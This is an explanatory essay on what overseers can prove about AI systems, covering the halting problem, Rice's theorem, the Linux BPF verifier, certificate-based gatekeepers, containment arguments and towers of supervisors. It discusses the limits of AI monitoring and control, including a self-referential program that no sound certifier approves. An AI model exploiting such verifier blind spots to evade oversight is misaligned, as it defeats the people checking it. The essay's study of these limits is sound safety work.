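# What an Overseer Can and Cannot Prove About an AI System's Behavior

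## What a proof about a program's behavior says

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a computer program does what its designers require. In AI safety, it is one possible way to obtain a guarantee. An overseer, meaning the person or program that decides whether an AI system may run, would allow the system to run only if given a proof that it will behave as required. How far this approach can go depends partly on the proven limits of programs that analyze other programs, and partly on what verification tools can do in practice. Programs a few lines long are enough to illustrate the basic ideas.

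Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, sets the problem up in miniature. An AI assistant writes short programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code alone whether each one may run. One of the rules is that a program never performs a forbidden operation. Let the forbidden operation be deleting an audit log, and let the assistant submit this program:

> For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, compute n². If n² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, delete the log.

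The program takes no input, so it has only one run, and that run never ends. The gatekeeper can test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a deletion does no damage. Suppose that after a million rounds the log is intact. The test has covered a million values of n and nothing beyond them. (With a program that does take input, testing also leaves out every input that nobody tried.)

A proof covers the rest. Every even number has the form 2k, and its square, 4k², leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4. Every odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square, 4(k² + k) + 1, leaves remainder 1. No square leaves remainder 2, so the program never reaches the deletion.

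Let B(p, t) mean that program p performs the forbidden operation within its first t steps. Then p is safe exactly when B(p, t) is false for every t. The gatekeeper can settle B(p, t) for any single t by running p for t steps. The difficulty is deciding whether it is false for every t.

In a version of the program with one line changed, n runs through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and the program deletes the log if n is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upward is such a sum, so this program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle, whose example this is, notes that nobody knows a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, and the conjecture was still open in November 2026. Every test so far has given the same result for both programs, but only the original has been proved safe.

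### Certificates and the search for them

An overseer that is itself a program needs proofs written in a proof system. A proof system, also called a theory, is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a program can check mechanically. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a proposal for the Linux operating system, describes such a checker. One of its rules permits the step from "A and B" to A, or to B, and the checker rejects any proof that uses the rule for anything else. The checker confirms that each line follows by a permitted rule and that the last line is the claim being proved, which requires no insight into why the proof works.

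A proof in this sense is one kind of certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a program can check in finite time. Other claims need only a simpler certificate. For example, the number of the step at which a program deletes the log is enough to certify that it does, because anyone can run the program to that step and check.

Checking a certificate always ends, but the search for one may run forever. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, described a machine that works through proofs one by one and so eventually finds every formula that a standard system of logic can prove. If a formula has no proof, the machine never stops, and at no point can an observer conclude from the failed search so far that no proof exists. A property is confirmable (textbooks say "computably enumerable") if some search eventually confirms every true case and never confirms a false one. A property is decidable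 if one program correctly answers yes or no in finite time for every case. Turing showed that provability in this logic is confirmable but not decidable. He distinguished this result from Gödel's, which concerns statements that a system can neither prove nor refute.

Pérez-Acle gives a short argument that a property is confirmable exactly when every program that has it also has a certificate. If every such program has a certificate, a search can confirm the property by trying all candidate certificates in turn. Conversely, if a search can confirm the property, the number of steps it takes on a given program can serve as that program's certificate. So every safe program could come with checkable evidence of its safety if and only if safety is confirmable.

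### A verifier that refuses every loop

A verifier is a program that tries to show that a system has a stated property. It is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

A slightly better verifier for programs without input scans the code for any jump back to an earlier instruction, which is how loops work, and refuses the program if it finds one. Without backward jumps, each instruction executes at most once, so a program of k instructions stops within k steps. The verifier can therefore run the program to its end in the sandbox and approve it if the log survives. This verifier is sound, and it is fast because its work grows in proportion to the length of the code. But it is badly incomplete,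 since it refuses both the squares program and a program that counts to ten and stops.

Linux used a rule like this on real machines. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, accepts small programs from users through a facility called BPF or eBPF, and a verifier must approve each one before it loads. A program that never stopped could disable the machine. Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, reported that the verifier prevented this by rejecting every program that contained a loop, which also excluded a wide range of useful programs. BPF programs take input, so watching one run is not enough to establish what a program will do on other inputs. The verifier also simulates every path the program could take from the first instruction, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page.

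The loop rule has since become less strict. Starovoitov (2019), in *[PATCH v3 bpf-next 4/9] bpf*, had the verifier simulate every iteration of a loop, so that a loop with a definite bound could pass. Zingerman, in *bpf verifier scalar evolution progress*, describes the verifier as still going through loops one iteration at a time, so that nested loops with quite modest bounds can exhaust its limit of a million instructions.

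Besides loops, mistaken refusals also arise because the verifier tracks many values as ranges. A range is an overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real program can do and possibly more. A guarantee that holds for the ranges therefore holds for the program, but an alarm may be false, for instance because it concerns a branch that no actual run can take. Sun proposes using certificates to settle such cases. A solver of more than 500,000 lines, running outside the kernel, looks for a proof that the alarm is false, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel checks that proof. In one example, the solver produced a 715-step proof that a suspicious branch was unreachable, and the verifier then continued. With this addition, 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had wrongly or needlessly rejected could pass.

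Bugs in the solver don't endanger the kernel, because a faulty proof fails the check. The kernel's users must still rely on the trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted. It includes the checker and the rest of the verifier, the hardware, and the specification, the formal statement of what programs must not do.

### Text and behavior, "never" and "eventually"

A semantic property is a property of what a program does, such as whether the log survives, rather than of its text, such as whether it contains a loop. Programs with different text can do the same thing. Before Starovoitov's change, BPF programmers would have the compiler replace a loop with a copy of its body for each iteration. The copied-out version could pass the verifier where the loop could not, although both did the same thing. Textual properties are usually easy to check, but an overseer seldom cares about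 them. Semantic properties matter more, and by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide any semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

Computer scientists distinguish between safety and liveness properties of a program's behavior. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes these definitions exact. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its final state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an execution in P, so the violation happens at an identifiable point. "The program never deletes the log" is a safety property. So is mutual exclusion, an example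 from the paper, which requires that two processes never enter a critical part of their code at the same time.

P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that lies in P. Examples are termination and the guarantee that every request eventually gets service. No finite record can refute such a guarantee, because however long a request has waited, the answer could still come. A guarantee with a deadline, such as "answers within ten seconds", is a safety property, because a finite record showing no answer within ten seconds refutes it.

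Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement that a program finish with the right answer combines "never finishes with a wrong answer" and "finishes". One proves safety by finding an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and typically proves liveness by finding a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever. An overseer who demands only safety may get very little, since, according to the newsletter Computer Things, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

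### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, given any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual short proof that this problem is undecidable. Suppose some program H always gives the right answer. We can then build a program q that takes the code of any program p as input and uses H to determine whether p halts on its own code. If H answers yes, q loops forever, and if H answers no, q stops at once. When q runs on its own code, it therefore loops if H answered that it would halt, and halts if H answered that it would not. H is wrong either way, so no program can always give the right answer. Logicians call this method diagonalization. It builds an object that consults a proposed procedure about itself and does the opposite of what the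 procedure answers.

Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Many textbooks credit the argument to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find nothing like it there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and the word "halt" does not appear in the paper. He did prove, among other things, that no program can decide for every machine whether it will ever print a given symbol. The gatekeeper's question is the same, with "delete the log" in place of "print a given symbol", so this older result is if anything a closer fit. The halting and printing problems are equivalent, because a program that could decide either could decide the other.

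The proof shows that no program can compute, for every program, whether it stops. In 1965 the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a very short version and concluded, too strongly, that no function giving the right answer for every program can exist. According to a historical essay by egdaylight, H. G. ApSimon objected that the function exists by definition, because each program either stops or does not.

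Although the halting problem is undecidable, it is always possible to confirm that a halting program halts, because the number of steps it takes serves as a certificate. Some programs can also be proved to run forever, such as the squares program, whose loop has no exit. But not every non-halting program can have a checkable certificate. If each one did, alternating between a search for the step at which a program stops and a search for a certificate that it never will would decide the halting problem, since one of the searches would always succeed.

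The same asymmetry applies to the forbidden operation, deleting the log. If we rewrite any program that never touches the log so that it deletes the log when it would have stopped, the new program is safe exactly when the old one runs forever. We can therefore confirm a violation by running the program until it deletes the log, but any sound verifier, including one that searches through every proof in a sound proof system, will miss some safe program. The Linux verifier is much less crude than one that refuses all loops, but no improvement will let a sound verifier for this requirement accept every safe program.

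### How much a theorem rules out

Undecidability concerns a single procedure that must handle every program. An overseer often has one particular system to judge, and undecidability does not rule out a proof about that system, just as it did not rule out the algebra about squares. Decidability is not the right notion for a single case, because a program that simply prints the correct answer always exists. If one program prints "safe" and another prints "unsafe", one of them is correct about the Goldbach program, but nobody knows which, and we would need a proof to find out.

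The theorem also applies only when the running time is unlimited. Whether a program deletes the log in its first T steps is decidable, because one can run it for T steps. Physical computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle even without a time limit. A program with m bits of memory, counting its place in the code, has at most 2^m configurations, and once it repeats one, it loops forever. For m = 1,000, reaching a repeat could take up to about 10³⁰¹ steps, which is why Pérez-Acle warns that a finite computation is not necessarily feasible.

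The argument about q also assumes that the verifier must give a verdict on every program. It does not apply to a verifier that may refuse or answer "unknown", which can be sound and always finish. The usefulness of such a tool depends on how often it rejects programs that people need, which one measures rather than proves. The Linux developers have been working for years to reduce that rate.

The last distinction is between code and the world. The proof about squares concerns a mathematical object, so it protects an actual log only if the machine runs the code correctly and nothing else on the machine deletes the file. Unlike deleting a file, harming someone is not an operation that one can point to in the code. An overseer could hope to prove that a program sends messages only to addresses on a list, but to prove that the messages hurt nobody, it would also need a world model, a formal description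 of the environment from which to work out the effects of the program's outputs. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) similarly separates results about formal mathematical models, including undecidability and Rice's theorem, from results about systems that learn about the world from observations.

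## Deciding whether any given AI is harmful

Even if an overseer had a perfect world model and an exact definition of harm, no program could determine for every AI system whether it is harmful. This follows from Rice's theorem.

### Rice's theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if any two programs that give the same output on every input either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and some don't.

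The usual proof generalizes the trick of rewriting a program so that it deletes a log instead of stopping. Suppose some verifier V decides the property P.

1. Take a program that loops forever on every input, and assume that it lacks P. (If it has P, use the opposite property instead, since a verifier that decides one decides the other.)
2. Because P is non-trivial, some program has it. Call that program b.
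3. Choose any program a and any input i. The aim is to find out whether a halts on i.
4. Write a new program t. Given an input n, t first runs a on i and throws the result away. Then it runs b on n and returns b's answer.
5. If a halts on i, t always reaches its second stage, so it behaves exactly like b and has P. If a runs forever on i, t never gets past its first stage, so it behaves like the looping program and lacks P.
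6. Give the text of t to V. "Yes" means that a halts on i, and "no" means that it does not.

Writing t is quick, and nobody has to run it. V would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so V cannot exist.

Rice's own version is about properties of the set of numbers that a program lists, perhaps forever. This suits an overseer better, because a program can do damage without returning a final answer. If each number stands for an action, "never performs action 7" is a property of the set. Rice also proved that if a program that lists nothing has a non-trivial property, then that property is not even confirmable, which is a stronger result than undecidability. Overseers will normally count a program that does nothing as safe, so the stronger result covers nearly any definition of safety based on which actions a program takes.

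### Questions outside the theorem

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Introductory material from Brown University gives the example of whether a Turing machine has three states, which anyone can check by counting them. The theorem does not cover running time either, since two programs can give the same answers at very different speeds.

Like the argument about halting, the theorem assumes a verifier that always gives a verdict. The Brown material describes a halting verifier whose positive answer means "definitely halts" and whose negative answer means only "might halt". Such a verifier can exist, and the Linux verifier is one.

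Rice's theorem also does not prevent anyone from settling a particular case. Rice allowed for this in 1953, writing that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

### A program that computes first and harms afterwards

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. The machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world. A function Harm(R, D) must determine whether running R on D would harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), lets the run go ahead only if the answer is no. The paper assumes that somebody can express all of this precisely in a programming language, which makes the overseer's task easier.

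"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" describes a program called HaltHarm, which runs any given program on a given input, in isolation so that the run itself can't harm anyone. If the run ends, HaltHarm calls HarmHumans, an operation that harms people and takes a finite time. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when the program inside it halts. A function Harm that always correctly decided whether a program would harm people could be applied to HaltHarm to solve the halting problem. No computable function can solve that problem, so Harm isn't computable.

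The proof is sound up to this point, and it concerns a test for all programs. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any program, that D can contain any input for such a simulation, and that the language of R includes HarmHumans. From this they conclude that containment is incomputable.

The assumption is too weak for that conclusion, because a machine that can run any program doesn't necessarily do harm when the program stops. For example, an interpreter could run whatever code it receives but skip every call to HarmHumans. It could still simulate any program, and it would harm nobody on any input. The proof relies on the same sort of isolation when it treats the computation inside HaltHarm as harmless.

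The assumption does matter for a system that carries out any code it receives, including harmful operations. No algorithm can decide, for every input, whether this one system will do harm. But the overseer can easily answer the main question, which is whether the system is safe to run without restrictions. It is not, because some inputs make it do harm.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the result with the fact that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, even though people can prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, and doubts that intelligence requires running them. It also accepts that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice.

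Alfonseca and colleagues considered and rejected restricted programs. They argue that machines able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change will need unrestricted programming languages, powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as input, and so can't be formally verified. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that computability theory neither supports nor refutes.

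Elsewhere, the paper makes more careful claims. It notes that some programs can be predicted to halt, and that approximate methods exist for problems like this one, though at best with a small error rate. It also discusses busy beavers, the machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm recognizes busy beavers of every size. The paper explains that the methods must therefore become more complex without limit as the machines grow, but that this does not make any particular size undecidable.

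The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond the theorem, though the text correctly reports that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would produce harm. By the theorem, every candidate test fails on some program, but different tests may fail on different programs. The headline would be justified only if there were a machine on which every test fails, or at least every test that people could find and trust.

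### Building only systems that halt

An overseer who can influence how systems are built has more options than one who can only judge finished systems. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the undecidability result and propose that developers start with a few components they have proved to have the desired property, then combine them only by operations they have proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

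The definition of acceptable behavior is assumed to be already written down as a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns true or false. The remaining task is to establish that the AI's outputs always pass.

Halting is Melo and colleagues' main example of a property that is preserved when components are combined. Each layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so a finite stack of layers also finishes after a fixed amount of work. Loops can break this guarantee. A language model runs its network repeatedly, adding a piece of text each time, until it produces an end marker, which might never happen. Developers therefore limit the number of steps. If an agent calls the model repeatedly, that outer loop needs a limit too. Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter, or an internal parameter that eventually forces the system into a final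 state it cannot leave.

If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, an overseer can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each result. This makes the question decidable, but the check is rarely practical. A message of only 125 characters, at eight bits each, is 1,000 bits long, so there are 2^1,000 possible inputs, far too many to run.

Another, much easier method is to build the judge into the system. Whenever the judge rejects an output, a filter replaces it with a default output that the judge is known to accept. Every final output then passes, and nobody needs to understand the network. Halting is essential because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives.

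This guarantee holds for any model that halts, but it requires an extra computation for every output and makes the system less useful whenever the default replaces a good answer. Most of the difficulty shifts to building the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that assesses one output at a time can miss harm that an agent does through a series of individually acceptable actions, such as many small payments that together empty an account. To catch that, it would have to assess the whole history.

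Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting also makes other non-trivial properties decidable, but this is false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. Take any program a and input i, and write a new program that, given a number n, runs a on i for n steps. It returns a forbidden output if a has stopped by then and a harmless one otherwise. The new program halts on every n, but it is harmless on every n exactly when a never halts on i, so a general test for harmlessness would solve the halting problem. Rice had already shown that restricting attention to functions that always return an answer does not help, even if the functions can be computed using only loops whose number of rounds is set before they start. The approach that Melo and colleagues describe therefore needs a limit on input length as well as on running time.

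Their other proposal for ensuring that a system stops is to give it a goal with a growing time penalty. The system's utility at time t is U = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is the penalty, which eventually exceeds any possible reward. A system that maximized U would have good reason to stop. But a trained system may not pursue the goal its developers specified, so the penalty cannot guarantee halting as a counter does.

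### All finite machines at once

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the overseer's problem remains even when systems are finite and halt. The argument starts from a theorem about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the relation "is connected to". A first-order sentence makes a statement about a structure, such as "every computer is connected to some other computer". In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it holds in all finite structures. There is also no algorithm that can confirm every sentence that does hold in all of them.

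The proof represents a program's computation as a table with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. For any program, one can write a logical sentence describing a table in which the first row shows the program's starting state, each later row follows from the previous one by the program's rules, and some row shows that the program has stopped. If the program halts, a finite table fits this description. If it runs forever, no finite table does, so the sentence's negation holds in every finite structure. A method for confirming that sentences hold in all finite structures would therefore also confirm that programs never halt, and no method can do this for every program that runs forever.

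Gumbau Mezquita treats the structures as possible hardware configurations. Exhaustive search can decide whether one configuration is safe, but no algorithm can certify safety across all of them in general. On this view, Melo and colleagues' guarantee is only local, whereas a general AI that rewrites itself could end up in any finite configuration.

However, Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when size has no upper limit. If the overseer sets a limit, only finitely many configurations remain (ignoring differences in labeling), so a search through them ends. The systems that Melo and colleagues propose have such limits by design. Even without a limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence, and particular requirements can still have simple proofs. For example, "In any queue, somebody is last" holds for finite queues of every length, and one can prove it by adding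 people one at a time.

Gumbau Mezquita next considers how hard it is to check a single finite structure. If the specification uses partial fixed-point logic, which adds unrestricted repetition to first-order logic, checking is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. It is then at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. The Linux verifier, for example, gives up completeness.

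This kind of hardness describes how the computation required grows with problem size across a whole family of problems, including the worst cases. Gumbau Mezquita illustrates this with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many to search. Yet a player can often prove that a given position is a forced mate in two by checking a small number of replies. The paper also asserts, without proof, that safety specifications for a self-improving AI need partial fixed-point logic. But the specification "the system never reaches a forbidden state" needs only a weaker logic, and checking it takes time polynomial in the number of states. This may not help much in practice, since a machine with m bits of memory can have 2^m states.

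### Safety after self-modification

The most original part of Gumbau Mezquita's paper concerns systems that change their own code. It represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each version's code into the next version's. Under this rule, two programs that do the same thing must have successors that do the same thing as each other. Let P be whatever property counts as safety. The theorem assumes that a program that never answers anything lacks P, that its successor also lacks P, and that at least one program with P has a successor without it. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor either both have P or both lack it.

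The proof applies Rice's theorem. Whether a program has the same status as its successor is a property of its behavior. This property is non-trivial because the silent program has it and the safe program with the unsafe successor lacks it. Here the silent program counts as unsafe, although the usual safety properties would count it as safe. The same proof works whenever some programs have the same status as their successors and others do not.

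Gumbau Mezquita draws two further conclusions that do not follow from the theorem. The first is that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even if we know the program itself is safe. The second is that we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behavior eventually stops changing.

The paper's own example refutes the claim about programs already known to be safe. In this example, a program is safe if it answers every input. Its successor gives the same answer to input 0 and hangs on all other inputs, so no successor is safe. For any program known to be safe, an algorithm can predict that the successor will be unsafe, and it will always be right. The theorem still holds, but only because no algorithm can decide which programs are safe to begin with.

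The claim is true under other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to input 0, and its successor responds to every input by running the old version on input 1 and then answering 0. A programmer can write a program that answers 0 to input 0 and performs any chosen computation on input 1. This program is clearly safe, but its successor is safe only if that computation halts.

The claim that behavior must stop changing also has a counterexample. Let a program again be safe if it answers every input. This time the successor runs the old version twice, once on input 0 and once on the actual input. If the two answers agree, it returns that answer plus one, and otherwise it hangs. This rule satisfies the theorem's assumptions, because a program that returns its input unchanged is safe and has an unsafe successor. But if we start with a program that answers 0 to every input, its first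 successor answers 1 to every input, the next answers 2, and so on. A short induction proves that every version is safe, although no two versions behave alike.

Whether an overseer can prove that safety will last therefore depends on the rule and the starting program. Gumbau Mezquita recognizes part of this when discussing containment. If developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, the theorem may no longer apply, but the system loses some capacity for self-improvement.

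### Towers of supervisors

Another possible remedy is to have a second AI supervise the first. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker or comparable systems help supervise stronger ones. Gumbau Mezquita considers a tower in which each system checks the one below, and argues that such a tower can never provide an unconditional guarantee.

According to the argument, a supervisor weaker than the system it checks sees only part of that system's behavior. For any finite set of inputs it examines, there is a system that behaves well on all of them and badly on others. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this problem would itself be a general, self-modifying AI. By the theorem on self-modification, no algorithm could certify in general that such a supervisor will keep supervising correctly. Adding another supervisor to check this one would raise the same problem, and the top supervisor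 would remain unchecked.

The point about finite sets of inputs is correct for testing, but a verifier that reads code can reach conclusions about inputs on which nobody has run the program, just as the proof about squares covers every n. A supervisor can also be simpler than the system it checks. The proof checker that Sun proposed for Linux is far smaller than the solver whose proofs it examines, and small enough for people to inspect. The theorem on self-modification does not apply to it because it does not modify itself.

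### One system at one time

A corollary in Gumbau Mezquita's paper states that certifying safety is decidable for any specific finite structure. According to the introduction, even a general AI can be verified at a single instant. But the paper argues that no algorithm can extend this certificate to whatever the system becomes next.

An overseer could respond by stopping the system after each change and checking the new version before it runs. Waiting for the check to finish keeps an unchecked version from running, but it makes the system slower and less available. Gumbau Mezquita objects that there is still no general guarantee about the repeated checks. But if a sound check fails or takes too long, the overseer can refuse the change and keep the previous version. This avoids running anything unverified, though the overseer may lose a safe improvement.

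Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey concludes that deductive impossibility results rule out 100% guarantees of security. That is correct for a universal test. Applying the conclusion to one particular AI would also require showing that the overseer's available proofs cannot establish that AI's safety. Every sound proof system fails to prove some safe programs safe, but neither Alfonseca and colleagues nor Gumbau Mezquita shows that any existing or planned AI is among them. For a neural network with fixed input length and a step limit, exhaustive checking would settle any property that a program can test on each input and output. The obstacles are the number of cases and the difficulty of writing the test.

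## A gatekeeper that asks for a certificate with every program

An overseer can avoid running dangerous programs by refusing everything it can't verify, if it has a definite standard for verification. Pérez-Acle works out the consequences of a strict standard that requires a certificate for every verdict, whether to permit or to forbid. The gatekeeper has exact rules, can read each program's code and has no time limit, so anything it still fails to do is due to the limits of computation.

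### Two rulebooks

The gatekeeper has a permissive rulebook, which describes programs it may run, and a prohibitive one, which describes programs it must refuse. Either may cover infinitely many programs, so each rulebook consists of a finite text R and a checking procedure V that always finishes. V(R, p, c) = 1 means that c is a valid certificate that R covers program p, and R covers p if at least one such certificate exists.

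A set of programs is confirmable if and only if every program in it has a certificate, so rulebooks of this kind describe exactly the confirmable sets.

Suppose one rulebook covered exactly the compliant programs and the other covered exactly the noncompliant ones. The gatekeeper could search for a certificate in both at once, and one search would always succeed, so the requirement would be decidable. If a requirement is undecidable, then at least one rulebook must omit a program it should cover or cover one it shouldn't.

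### Three requirements

Pérez-Acle considers three requirements separately.

- **No forbidden action.** As before, B(p, t) means that p performs the forbidden action within t steps.
- **No leak.** The program receives a secret h, which is 0 or 1. Out(p, h) is the whole sequence of values, possibly endless, that p publishes when the secret is h. An observer sees the values and their order but not their timing, and can't tell a program that has stopped from one that is still running silently.
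- **An eventual answer.** A(p, n, t) means that p has answered request n within t steps. There is no deadline, and any answer will do.

| Requirement | p complies exactly when | Can a search confirm every violation? | Can a search confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action | for all t, not B(p, t) | Yes | No |
| No leak | Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1) | No | No |
| An eventual answer | for all n there is a t with A(p, n, t) | No | No |

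Every "no" in the table has the same kind of proof. For any program a and input i, we can write a new program that belongs to the category in question exactly when a runs forever on i. A search that confirmed every member of the category would then confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

For the forbidden action, the new program runs program a on input i and performs the action if a halts, as in Alfonseca and colleagues' argument about harm. The gatekeeper can still confirm a violation by running a program until it performs the action.

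To show that compliance with the secrecy requirement isn't confirmable, we can have the new program run a on i and publish the secret if a halts. If a runs forever, the program publishes nothing under either secret, so it complies. To show that violations aren't confirmable either, we can have the new program publish 0 at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs a on i and publishes 0 only if a halts. This program leaks exactly when a runs forever, because only then is the 0 missing from the second sequence. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as when the first published value is 5 under one secret and 6 under the other. Leaks that involve a missing value are hard to confirm because the value might still appear.

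A similar construction works for the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer. For compliance, the new program handles request n by running a on i for n steps. It loops forever if a has halted by then and answers otherwise, so it answers every request exactly when a runs forever. For violations, the new program ignores the request, runs a on i, and answers if a halts, so requests go unanswered exactly when a runs forever.

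### Programs that wait for a counterexample

In Pérez-Acle's version of the Goldbach program, the forbidden action is opening a safe instead of deleting a log. The program opens the safe if it finds an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. A rulebook that lists this program as permitted might be sound, but nobody could tell without a proof of the conjecture.

Testing does not reveal this difficulty. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, and it passed every test. A control program designed to open the safe when it found a square of at least one million failed at step 1,001.

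Whether a gatekeeper can certify a program may change when mathematicians find a new proof. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, can also be expressed as the claim that a certain search never finds a counterexample. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and predicted that mathematicians would accept it before anybody fully understood it. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A gatekeeper could now use the proof to certify a program that it would have had to refuse before.

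The theorem is that no sound rulebook clears every safe program. Many safe programs can still be cleared for good, such as one that deletes a log only if some square number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, which no square does. Pérez-Acle therefore goes too far in writing that "no safe program can be cleared for good".

### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle also proves a general theorem about requirements that depend only on visible behavior, meaning the forbidden actions, published values and answers that a program produces on each input. A finite record is a finite list of such events for finitely many inputs. A program matches the record if its behavior on those inputs begins with the listed events, whatever it does next. A set of programs defined by such a requirement is confirmable if and only if some procedure can list finite records such that the set consists of exactly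 the programs that match at least one of them.

If such records exist, the gatekeeper can confirm membership by running a program on the inputs in each record and waiting for a match. Conversely, Pérez-Acle shows that any confirmable set must meet two conditions.

1. A program can't leave the set by doing more. Suppose p is in the set, but q, which does everything p does and then something else, is not. Write a program that imitates p while secretly running a on i, and that continues like q if a halts. This program is in the set exactly when a runs forever, so the set can't be confirmable.
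2. A finite part of a program's behavior must be enough to put it in the set. Suppose p is in the set, but no program that shows only a finite part of p's behavior is. Write a program that imitates p until a halts and then goes silent. On inputs larger than the number of steps a takes, it is silent from the start. If a halts, the program has therefore shown only a finite part of p's behavior and is outside the set. Again, it is in the set exactly when a runs forever.

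Programs that open the safe meet both conditions, since one record of the safe opening is enough to prove it. Programs that never open the safe fail the first condition, because a program that has done nothing yet may still open it later. Programs that answer every request fail the second condition, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests. Programs that leak the secret fail the first condition. For example, a program that publishes 1 only when the secret is 0 leaks, but it would not leak if it also published 1 when the secret was 1.

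So if a requirement permits some programs and forbids others, whichever group contains the silent program isn't confirmable. Rice had already proved the corresponding result for programs that list numbers.

Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules and want certificates of compliance to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts or calling an audit function on a particular input. The first condition seriously limits this advice, because once a finite record has established compliance, nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. A program that calls the audit function and then opens the safe still complies, so rules of this form can supplement a prohibition but can't replace it.

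### A safe program that the rulebook omits

For any sound permissive rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, q, that the rulebook fails to cover. The program contains the rulebook's checking procedure and has access to its own code, which a standard theorem by Kleene makes possible. It searches for a certificate that the rulebook covers q, and opens the safe if it finds one.

If the rulebook covered q, q would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would cover an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore doesn't cover q. The search then never ends and q never opens the safe, so q is a safe program that the rulebook leaves out.

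If the certifier's code is n bits long, q needs only n bits plus a fixed amount of additional code. Pérez-Acle built a q for each of four simple certifiers, one of which approved programs whose text contained no forbidden operation. The certifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the additional code was 938 to 949 characters. None of the four certified its own q, and no q opened the safe in 100,000 steps. For short certifiers, q is therefore much longer than n bits, because most of it is the additional code.

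The same method works for leaks and answers, but one of the paper's proofs needs a small correction. To show that a rulebook omits some program that answers every request, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate, loops forever if it finds one, and answers otherwise. But an unlimited search never ends if it finds nothing, so this program would never answer. The proof works if the program tries only the first n certificates on request n.

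The gatekeeper's designer could add q to the rulebook, since the proof shows that q is safe if the old rulebook is sound. But the enlarged rulebook would omit another safe program, constructed in the same way. Every sound rulebook for this requirement omits infinitely many safe programs, because if it omitted only finitely many, adding them would make it exact, which is impossible. The omitted programs are not necessarily useful, however. For example, q does nothing observable.

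### Deciding within a time limit

Many real systems limit how long a program may run. For example, Ethereum, a blockchain that executes programs, limits the computation in each transaction. If the limit is T steps and the gatekeeper considers only a fixed number of requests, it can decide all three requirements just by running the program.
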